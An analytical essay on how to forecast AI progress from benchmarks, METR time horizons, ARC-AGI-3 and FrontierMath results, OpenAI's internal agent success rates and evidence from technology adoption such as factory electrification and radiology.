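The inference Brooks describes, from success at one task to ability at another, is less unreliable for large language models than it was for Deep Blue, because one language model can serve many applications. A model's abilities do occur together, but not in the same combinations as a person's.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, and won a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. Yet the model scored 7.8% on a set of simple puzzle games that untrained members of the public can play. The way the testers ran the model explains part of this result, but such a low score would be very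 surprising from a person with the other three achievements.

Single cases like these can support either side. A better test is whether a model's results on some benchmarks predict its results on others.

### The model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a statistical model that makes such predictions. Epoch AI uses the same approach, on a different numerical scale, for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The model gives each AI system a capability C, and gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

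score = σ(α · (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic curve again, with capability in place of time. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability grows, and it is steep when the benchmark's questions are about equally hard.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The fitting adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. GPT-5 and a model from 2020 may have no useful benchmark in common, but each shares some benchmarks with models in between, and that overlap puts everything on one scale.

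Adding the same number to every capability (C) and difficulty (D) would leave the predictions unchanged, as would stretching the scale and shrinking the slopes to match. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, to 0 and its slope to 1. They estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60, so its predicted WinoGrande score is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)), or 83%. OpenAI had reported 87.5%.

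The table adds an invented harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4.

| Model | Capability | Predicted score on WinoGrande | Predicted score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 89% | 16% |
| o1 (high effort) | 2.28 | 91% | 29% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2.65 | 93% | 65% |

GPT-5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4 on WinoGrande, the first benchmark, and 62 points higher on the second. Someone who looked only at WinoGrande would have thought progress had nearly stopped.

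On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models. Capability (C) also predicted METR's time horizons, which were not part of the fit. Ho and colleagues found that the horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69·C − 4.58), which gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, close to METR's own figures. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, predicted the horizon worse than guessing the average, even though METR's tasks are mostly about software. A forecaster with many scores should therefore trust the combination over any one of them.

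The index also has the faults of the benchmarks it combines. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning and covers only part of economically useful work. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it twice the weight. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, since few models have done well on them so far.

The choice of tests can greatly affect scores on an index. In late 2026 the research firm Artificial Analysis added many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks to its composite index. The Chinese open models on the index had not changed, but Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* reported that their scores fell by tens of percent from one day to the next.

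### Whether one ability explains the scores

A single number can predict so many scores only if the scores rise and fall together. Ho and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that two underlying dimensions were enough to explain most of the differences between models. The first was close to general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a common profile among Anthropic's Claude models.

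Ho and colleagues saw the same pattern in their prediction errors. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The researchers took this as weak evidence that the two companies were training for different things.

In an earlier factor analysis of 29 language models on 27 tasks, Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) described performance better than one. The number of factors depends partly on which models and tasks the analyst includes, so these findings contradict each other less than they seem to.

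Even a very strong common factor need not be a single ability. Suppose that skill at mathematics and skill at law have nothing to do with each other inside a model, but that both improve when a developer spends more on training. Let spending vary between models with a standard deviation of 3, and let each skill also have a separate part with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the two skills is then

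3² / (3² + 1²) = 0.9

If models' scores on different tasks were correlated only because of developers' budgets, an analyst would still find one dominant factor, the budget, but the correlation would be zero among models with equal budgets. Real samples are prone to this problem because they mix small, old models with large, new ones that are better at nearly everything.

As long as developers keep improving all the skills together, forecasters can use a higher score in mathematics to predict a higher score in law without knowing why the two are correlated. If a developer trains a model heavily on mathematics alone, the prediction holds only if both skills depend on something shared inside the model. Correlations between finished models can't show whether they do, so researchers have to train a model on one kind of task and measure how much it improves at others.

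The factor drawn from benchmark scores also reflects only what people have tested. Nearly all benchmarks consist of short tasks with a known answer, so a factor that is general across them may not extend to long tasks with no known answer.

### Time horizons in other domains

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR tested whether its own trend was specific to software. It estimated 50% time horizons from benchmarks in several other fields, using published results and estimates of how long the tasks take people.

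Horizons grew at similar rates in most fields. In software, programming contests, school mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. On computer use, where a model operates programs through the screen as a person does, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at about the same rate. Driving was the clearest exception. The horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance system doubled only about once every twenty months.

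When two domains grow at the same rate, a gap in level amounts to a time lag. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was a little over two years behind software. A difference in growth rates matters more. If software doubles three times a year and driving 0.6 times, the ratio between them grows more than fivefold every year, and success in software becomes a steadily worse guide to when driving will catch up.

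The comparison is good evidence that METR's software trend was not a fluke, but it is rougher than METR's main measurements. Human times for many of the tasks were estimates, and METR warned that the time horizon is not always a suitable measure. A two-hour film takes longer to watch than a short clip, for example, but a question about it isn't necessarily harder. The comparison also covered only fields that already had a benchmark.

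It still seems to be the only comparison this broad. METR repeats the comparison's main finding on its time horizons web page, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. METR's November 2026 update, in which performance lagged on tasks requiring judgement, is consistent with that finding. Two results from September 2026 show how much a system can now achieve in fields where scoring is easy.

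### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 contains its hardest, research-level problems. Mathematicians wrote each problem to have a definite answer that is hard to guess and that a program can check. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 (OpenAI gives the score as 98%) and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

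The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch cut Tier 4 to 43 problems and corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Wrong answer keys can explain only a little of the rise. If 42% of the original keys had been wrong, a perfect solver would have scored 58%, and a model that scored 5% would have scored about 9% with correct keys.

Leaked answers are another possible worry, because OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems. But Epoch withheld the solutions to some of these problems, and a model has to solve those too to get a nearly perfect score.

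The result is strong evidence that Astra can solve very hard, clearly stated problems in many branches of mathematics, including some that would take a specialist weeks. This is a far broader ability than playing chess. The result doesn't show that Astra can decide which questions are worth asking, and a correct final answer doesn't prove that the reasoning behind it was sound. OpenAI's claims to have solved open problems are better evidence of sound reasoning, since mathematicians can check a full proof and nobody could have trained the model on the answer.

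Mathematics, like programming, has the advantage that a program can check the answers. A forecaster who extrapolates from this result to medicine or management has to explain what would replace the checking program.

### ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% or 99.9%

Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation built its benchmarks to measure how a system copes with something unfamiliar, which FrontierMath leaves out. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest benchmark, a collection of small puzzle games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols. There are 25 public games and two private sets of 55, and the private games were designed to be harder than the public ones and different from them.

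The score compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

If people need 10 actions to finish a level, a system that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so the weights in a five-level game are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A system that matches the human baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%. The foundation limits credit for beating the human baseline, so a lucky shortcut on one level can't make up for failing another.

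When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two best scores for Astra on the same private set, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The model sees the game and selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when that gets too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

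| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. It also corrected a popular comparison, which TNW had itself published, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra's comparable score is 62.7%, which is still a very large gain, eightfold in a few months.

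The argument for the higher score is that people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. OpenAI had found in July that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model repeatedly had to work out the game again. Keeping the reasoning and adding compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in arguing for the higher score, but it already used both features in its products, and neither contains any knowledge of the puzzles.

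Chollet accepted much of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer, if the company reports them clearly. The case for the lower score is that all models face the same conditions, which makes it better for tracking progress over time or comparing companies. ARC Prize, which now publishes both scores, also believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to manage its own notes.

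The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI estimated from the records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Since the private games are harder, Astra probably beat the average tester even on the standard harness.

ARC Prize's researchers had thought that AI systems might solve the games but would need far more exploration than people. But with the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This makes it hard to maintain the strict reading of Chollet's argument, that such models owe their skill to training and can't learn a new task efficiently.

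The result is still open to a weaker reading, because the benchmark counts only the actions taken inside a game and not what the model learned beforehand. Chollet's definition requires a measure to control for that experience. The format had been public for nearly six months when Astra came out, and outsiders can't check Astra's training data for similar games. Astra's 99.9% run also cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human testers cost about $13 per game they attempted.

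Some of the difficulty may have come from the input format rather than the reasoning. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several forms. The model used 200 to 300 actions and failed when it received the grid as raw numbers. It needed 12 to 24 actions with a picture of the same grid, and 6 when it could also write search programs, compared with about 10 for people. Each result comes from a single trial, so the exact numbers mean little. The foundation disputes the general point because a model with a good harness had solved some games in the original format. Still, a low score on this benchmark is weaker evidence of poor reasoning than it appeared in March.

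ARC Prize called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was not claiming the model had general intelligence. The games are small and fully predictable, and each has a fixed goal. Astra has shown that it can work out hidden rules in such games about as efficiently as people do. Much intellectual work has no hidden rule to find, and the person doing it has to decide what counts as finished.

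### Questions to ask of a new success

A forecaster reading about the next impressive result should first ask how much of the system people built for that task. The foundation tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness that a Duke University team had designed with a few of the public games in mind. On a variant of one game, the harness raised the score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the score was 0% with or without it. The first score owed a good deal to the designers' intelligence, and the gain didn't transfer to the other game. The foundation also released a program that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves, so even a perfect score can mean little on its own.

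It also matters whether the same system can do other tasks. "The same system" should mean the same trained model with the same general tools, because one brand name can cover several specialised systems. AlphaZero fails this test because it used a separately trained model for each game, while Astra passes it across mathematics, coding and puzzles. Passing is stronger evidence of general ability when the tasks are very different, so success at a second programming language adds little to success at a first.

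The strength of the evidence also depends on whether a program can check the answers. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that current reasoning models can automate a field if the base model has enough knowledge of it and the field provides exact feedback on what is correct. The foundation concludes that AI reasoning is tied to knowledge of a subject in a way that human reasoning is not, and that progress will come first in fields where it pays to collect the data and build the checking programs. Astra's results on the foundation's own games suggest that AI reasoning depends less on knowledge than the paper supposed, but they don't weaken the condition about feedback, because a game shows at once whether the player has won. Success in a field without such feedback is stronger evidence of general ability, but it is harder to confirm because people have to judge it.

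The last thing to check is how unfamiliar the test cases were. A private test is not enough if its questions closely resemble public ones, because developers can generate millions of similar examples and train on them. While checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier ARC benchmark, the foundation noticed that the model used the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 means green, although the code was not in the prompt. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC material.

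One way to test whether a benchmark gain reflects general ability is to try the same model on a similar benchmark that its developers could not have aimed at. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the record on ARC-AGI-3, to 30.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares that result with the model's performance on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller. Opus 5 did very well on a puzzle with common mechanics, but worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought the pattern was consistent with training on games of this type. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, replied that one unusual game could be an isolated setback, and Ning later agreed that the model had improved on Witness as a whole. If the smaller gain on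 Witness is closer to the model's gain in general ability, most of the jump on ARC-AGI-3 was specific to games like those in the benchmark.

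## What real use adds to test results

A gain that carries over from one test to another may not carry over to real work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the early example of language models that, by 2018, outscored people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

Work often lacks the clear goal and marking scheme of a benchmark task. Lee notes that a workplace task often depends on other tasks and people, that its goal may change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well. Newsroom America reports that in one of the judgement tasks from its November 2026 update, METR asked AI systems to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. A similar gap appears in science. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that leading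 models beat human chemists on average on a chemistry benchmark, but that the best systems scored below 20% at replicating astrophysics papers.

Records of real use show how a system handles vague requests and missing context, which tests leave out. But these records also reflect prices, habits, regulations and managers' decisions, so a forecaster has to work out how much of a good or bad record is due to the technology.

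### Reliability and the 80% time horizon

METR's best-known time horizons are for a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept. METR also calculates 80% horizons from the same fitted curve. These are much shorter, although Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that they have still grown exponentially over the years.

Toby Ord proposed a simple rule linking the two in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an AI agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of finishing the task then falls the way a radioactive sample decays:

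p = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. A task of length 2h has a 25% chance of success because the agent has to survive two half-lives. Setting the chance of success, p, to 0.8 gives t = h·log₂(1.25), or about 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

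The table compares Ord's rule with METR's estimates. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from a forum comment by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, which cites METR's report on GPT-5. METR announced the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

| System | 50% horizon | 80% horizon by Ord's rule | METR's 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 22% |
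| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | at least 5 hours | 3 to 4 hours | at most 19–25% |

Some accounts put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, while Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts it at 4 hours. Naam may have read the rounder number off a logarithmic chart, where the two values lie close together. Either way, the horizon is shorter than Ord's rule predicts.

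The rule is therefore too optimistic for all four systems. METR's choice of formula could explain part of the shortfall, since a logistic curve with a slope (β) of 1 always puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon. But it can't explain the result for Claude Opus 4.5, which did unusually well on long tasks without becoming more dependable on short ones.

A more likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 8 hours on the rest. Ord's rule holds exactly within each group. Across all tasks, though, the 50% horizon is about 90 minutes and the 80% horizon about 20 minutes, a ratio of 22%, because the harder group lowers the success rate even on short tasks. Ord also observed that people's success falls more slowly with task length than his rule implies, perhaps because they catch their own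 mistakes.

Marcus complains that there are no figures for 95% or 99% success, the levels many jobs need. Judging by the table, dividing the 50% horizon by a fixed number seems a poor way to estimate them, since it would have given Claude Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon more than three times too long.

### How often OpenAI's agents succeed at real research tasks

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed record of AI agents doing real work. The tasks are ones that its researchers give to coding agents, AI systems that write and run software largely on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, estimates how often the agents succeeded without human help:

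| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The next table adds figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories, and others are single activities within them.

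| Work given to agents, August to October 2026 | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users (inference and serving) | 25% |

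This order differs from what benchmark scores would suggest. Coding is among language models' strongest subjects on tests, yet one kind of coding comes last here and communication does well. This may be partly because of how the work is marked, since a mediocre status report may pass but a program that doesn't run has clearly failed. OpenAI calls this uneven pattern jagged. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose measuring it with a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses.

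OpenAI's September report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes how the company estimates success. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. It left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If a fifth of sessions were uncertain, a reported rate of 46% could correspond to a true rate between 37% and 57%, depending on how many of those sessions succeeded.

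According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, so the September and November reports don't form one series. The September report found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The November rates count only unaided successes, so they understate what agents can do with occasional help. But TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

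The rise since March is also hard to interpret because, as OpenAI warns, researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do. If agents succeed on 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of serving-code jobs, a researcher who goes from delegating only serving code to a mix of 39% monitoring and 61% serving code will see the success rate rise from 25% to 46%, even if the agents haven't improved. OpenAI's September report gives some reason to suspect such a shift. In January, researchers used agents mostly for research and infrastructure code. By August, they were using them notably more for monitoring and technical help, which have high success rates.

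But researchers who come to trust agents may also give them harder problems of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. To measure the models' improvement separately from changes in the requests, OpenAI would have to give successive models the same sample of past requests. Without that test, the doubling is good evidence that agents finish more of the work they are given, but weaker evidence of how much the models improved.

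### Whether benchmarks overstate real ability thirtyfold

Naam argues that figures like these contradict METR's chart. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam then predicts this 80% horizon for each company from its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points. The predictions are roughly 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times the real figures.

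The prediction for OpenAI is plausible, though Naam didn't measure it directly. GPT-6 Astra's reported 50% horizon is 40 hours. If its 80% horizon is about a fifth of that, as with GPT-5, it would be about 8 hours.

Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure in the benchmarks' favour, raising it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. Without that adjustment, the gap would be wider than 33-fold.

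However, the two kinds of horizon define task length differently. METR's times come from people new to the particular task, according to its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An OpenAI researcher working on familiar code would need less time. Naam reports estimates that the difference could be as much as tenfold, but points out that his gaps are larger. A tenfold correction would leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold, or seven to eight months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Ten is the top of the estimated range, so the remaining gaps are probably larger.

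The size of the gap also depends on the success rate. A rough estimate of OpenAI's real horizons comes from fitting METR's logistic formula to the two success rates for each month, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths:

| Horizon on OpenAI's real tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, which is close to METR's. The 80% horizon barely changed. Naam's claim that the gap is growing quickly applies to 80% success, and on these figures it would be much weaker at 50%.

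The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because both success rates come from much longer tasks. If the October rate for the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and if it were 37%, the horizon would be 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would change by only about 7 minutes either way.

In October, success fell slowly as tasks got longer (the slope, β, was about 0.66), so a small difference in success corresponds to a large difference in task length. At 50% success, GPT-6 Astra's benchmark horizon of 40 hours is about 18 times the horizon in real use, compared with Naam's 33 times at 80%. A benchmark curve through the 50% and 80% points predicts 99% success on a 16-minute task. Naam's 33-fold gap in length therefore corresponds to 99% success on tests and 80% in practice, which sounds like a much smaller gap.

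The fall from 99% to 80% still matters to anyone who has to check the work, but it needn't mean that the agent is much less capable than its test results suggest. Suppose a share b of requests will fail whatever the agent does, because they are unclear or a tool is broken. Then:

overall success = (1 − b) · p

p is the agent's success rate on sound requests. If b is 10%, the agent needs to succeed on 89% of sound requests to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.66, that higher requirement cuts the 80% horizon to about a third of its length. If b were above 20%, no agent could reach 80% on tasks of any length. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures, but his result is very sensitive to how many he removes.

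A steady share of requests that would fail with any model, for example because a tool is broken, could also explain why the 80% horizon hardly grew. Naam is right that a manager can't use METR's chart to decide how long a job to give a model, but his figures are weaker evidence about what the models could do with clear instructions and working tools.

### Why a useful technology can spread slowly

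Outside AI companies, many organisations have barely begun to give agents real work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that we should expect this even if models keep improving, because people, firms and institutions can change only so fast. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but the paper cites an estimate that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

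Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported good accuracy, but an independent study at a hospital found that the tool missed two-thirds of cases. Results like that give hospitals good reason to test each new product slowly, including products that turn out to work.

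Factory electrification is the usual precedent. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David used its history to try to explain why computers had so far done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. In 1900, electric motors still supplied under 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not pass half until around 1920.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, with belts running down to the machines. Owners kept the machines close to the shafts, often on several floors, and a single breakdown could stop a whole section. Many of the first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. That saved some fuel but left the work organised as before.

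The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then build light, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work and turn off the ones they weren't using. Few did this quickly, because their old buildings and steam engines still had years of use left and engineers had to learn the new designs. Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of that rise to the spread of electric motors.

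A forecaster who judged electric power by its 5% share in 1900 would have greatly underestimated it. The delay was partly organisational, but electricity also became much cheaper and engineers improved the motors. AI needn't take forty years, because companies can start using it over the internet on computers they already own, without a new building. The closest parallel is with firms that add AI to an unchanged process and gain little, like the early factories that used electric motors to drive their steam-age shafts.

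Radiology shows how a technology can be good at a task without replacing the people who do it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Nine years later, the United States had a shortage of radiologists. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, vacancy rates were at record levels, and average pay had reached $520,000, 48% higher than in 2015. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since Hinton's remark.

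These figures refute the advice to stop training radiologists, but they are weaker evidence about whether AI can read scans. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on other duties, such as talking to patients and colleagues, overseeing scans and teaching. Even software that read scans perfectly would therefore have left most of the job, and doctors may order more scans when reading them gets cheaper. Regulators and insurers also slow the switch to software that works alone.

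Limited capability was an obstacle too. Many approved products look for only one or a few conditions, and some do worse on scans from hospitals other than those that supplied their training data. Published test results don't show how much this mattered, because few of them come from clinics. R&D World describes a review of more than 500 clinical AI studies across many branches of medicine, in which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data. A forecaster looking only at radiologists' employment couldn't tell which of these causes mattered most.

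### Usage, output and productivity

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. About 4% said yes in autumn 2023 and about 9% two years later. The question covered only the use of AI to produce goods or services. The Bureau then widened it to cover any business function, and the share jumped. A single curve joining the old and new figures would show a surge that came mostly from the change in wording.

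On the new question, adoption rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If adoption follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, more than half of businesses will have adopted AI in a little over three years. But the survey measures how many businesses have started using AI, not how much work AI does for them, so a shop that drafts an occasional email with a chatbot counts the same as a company that uses agents for most of its programming.

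OpenAI measures how heavily its own researchers use agents. The median researcher's use would have cost an outside customer more than $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. Agents' running time reached 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). EconoTimes adds that the rising dollar figures also reflect a move to more expensive models. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that running time measures activity and is weak evidence of the quality of the work.

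OpenAI's researchers seem to value the agents. In one internal poll, 27 out of 28 said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep frontier agents for three months. But respondents didn't have to make either trade.

OpenAI's use of agents grew much faster than its models improved. TechRadar reports that the company's internal capability index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since late 2024. The two indexes combine different benchmarks, so even that small difference may not be real. The comparison can't show what agents contributed in October, because the 16.4 points are an average over more than a year and new ideas take months to reach a finished model.

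Software development in general shows a similar gap between activity and results. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

A simple model shows how both figures could be true even if the extra code is useful. Suppose writing code takes a share f of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases from the same amount of work is then multiplied by:

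1 / ((1 − f) + f/2.8)

If writing code makes up about 36% of the work, and design, testing, review and deciding what to build make up the rest, a 180% rise in coding would bring only 30% more releases. This calculation doesn't account for the flat downloads. The new programs may have been of little use, or they may have competed for the same users.

METR's developer trial measured time saved more directly. In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use it. The trial was small and tested early-2025 tools on familiar code, so its result doesn't apply to programmers in general or to the agents of late 2026.

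METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a longer trial, then under way, that repeated and extended the original. METR reported in February 2026 that programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but neither result ruled out zero effect. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because programmers who relied on AI had declined to take part or had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. In this case, fast adoption made the benefit harder to measure. METR has since looked for other methods, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

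The trial also shows that self-reports can be unreliable, since the programmers got even the direction of the effect wrong. In METR's later study of Anthropic, employees who used the company's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, while the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. These figures measure different things, but a forecaster who used the first to predict the second would have greatly overestimated it.

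### What adoption can show about capability

Fast adoption is fairly good evidence that a technology can do something people want, especially if they pay the full price and keep using it. It is weaker evidence when investors subsidise the price or managers order staff to use the product. It is also evidence only about the work people give the technology. For example, OpenAI's researchers rely on agents to watch training runs, but they still choose the research priorities themselves.

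Slow adoption is usually weak evidence that a technology can't do the job, because capable technologies often spread slowly too. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that AI can't do some kind of work. If it can't, adoption has, say, a 95% chance of being slow. If it can, adoption might still have a 70% chance of being slow, because of regulation, old equipment and habit. After seeing slow adoption, the forecaster should raise the probability that AI can't do the work only from 50% to 58%.

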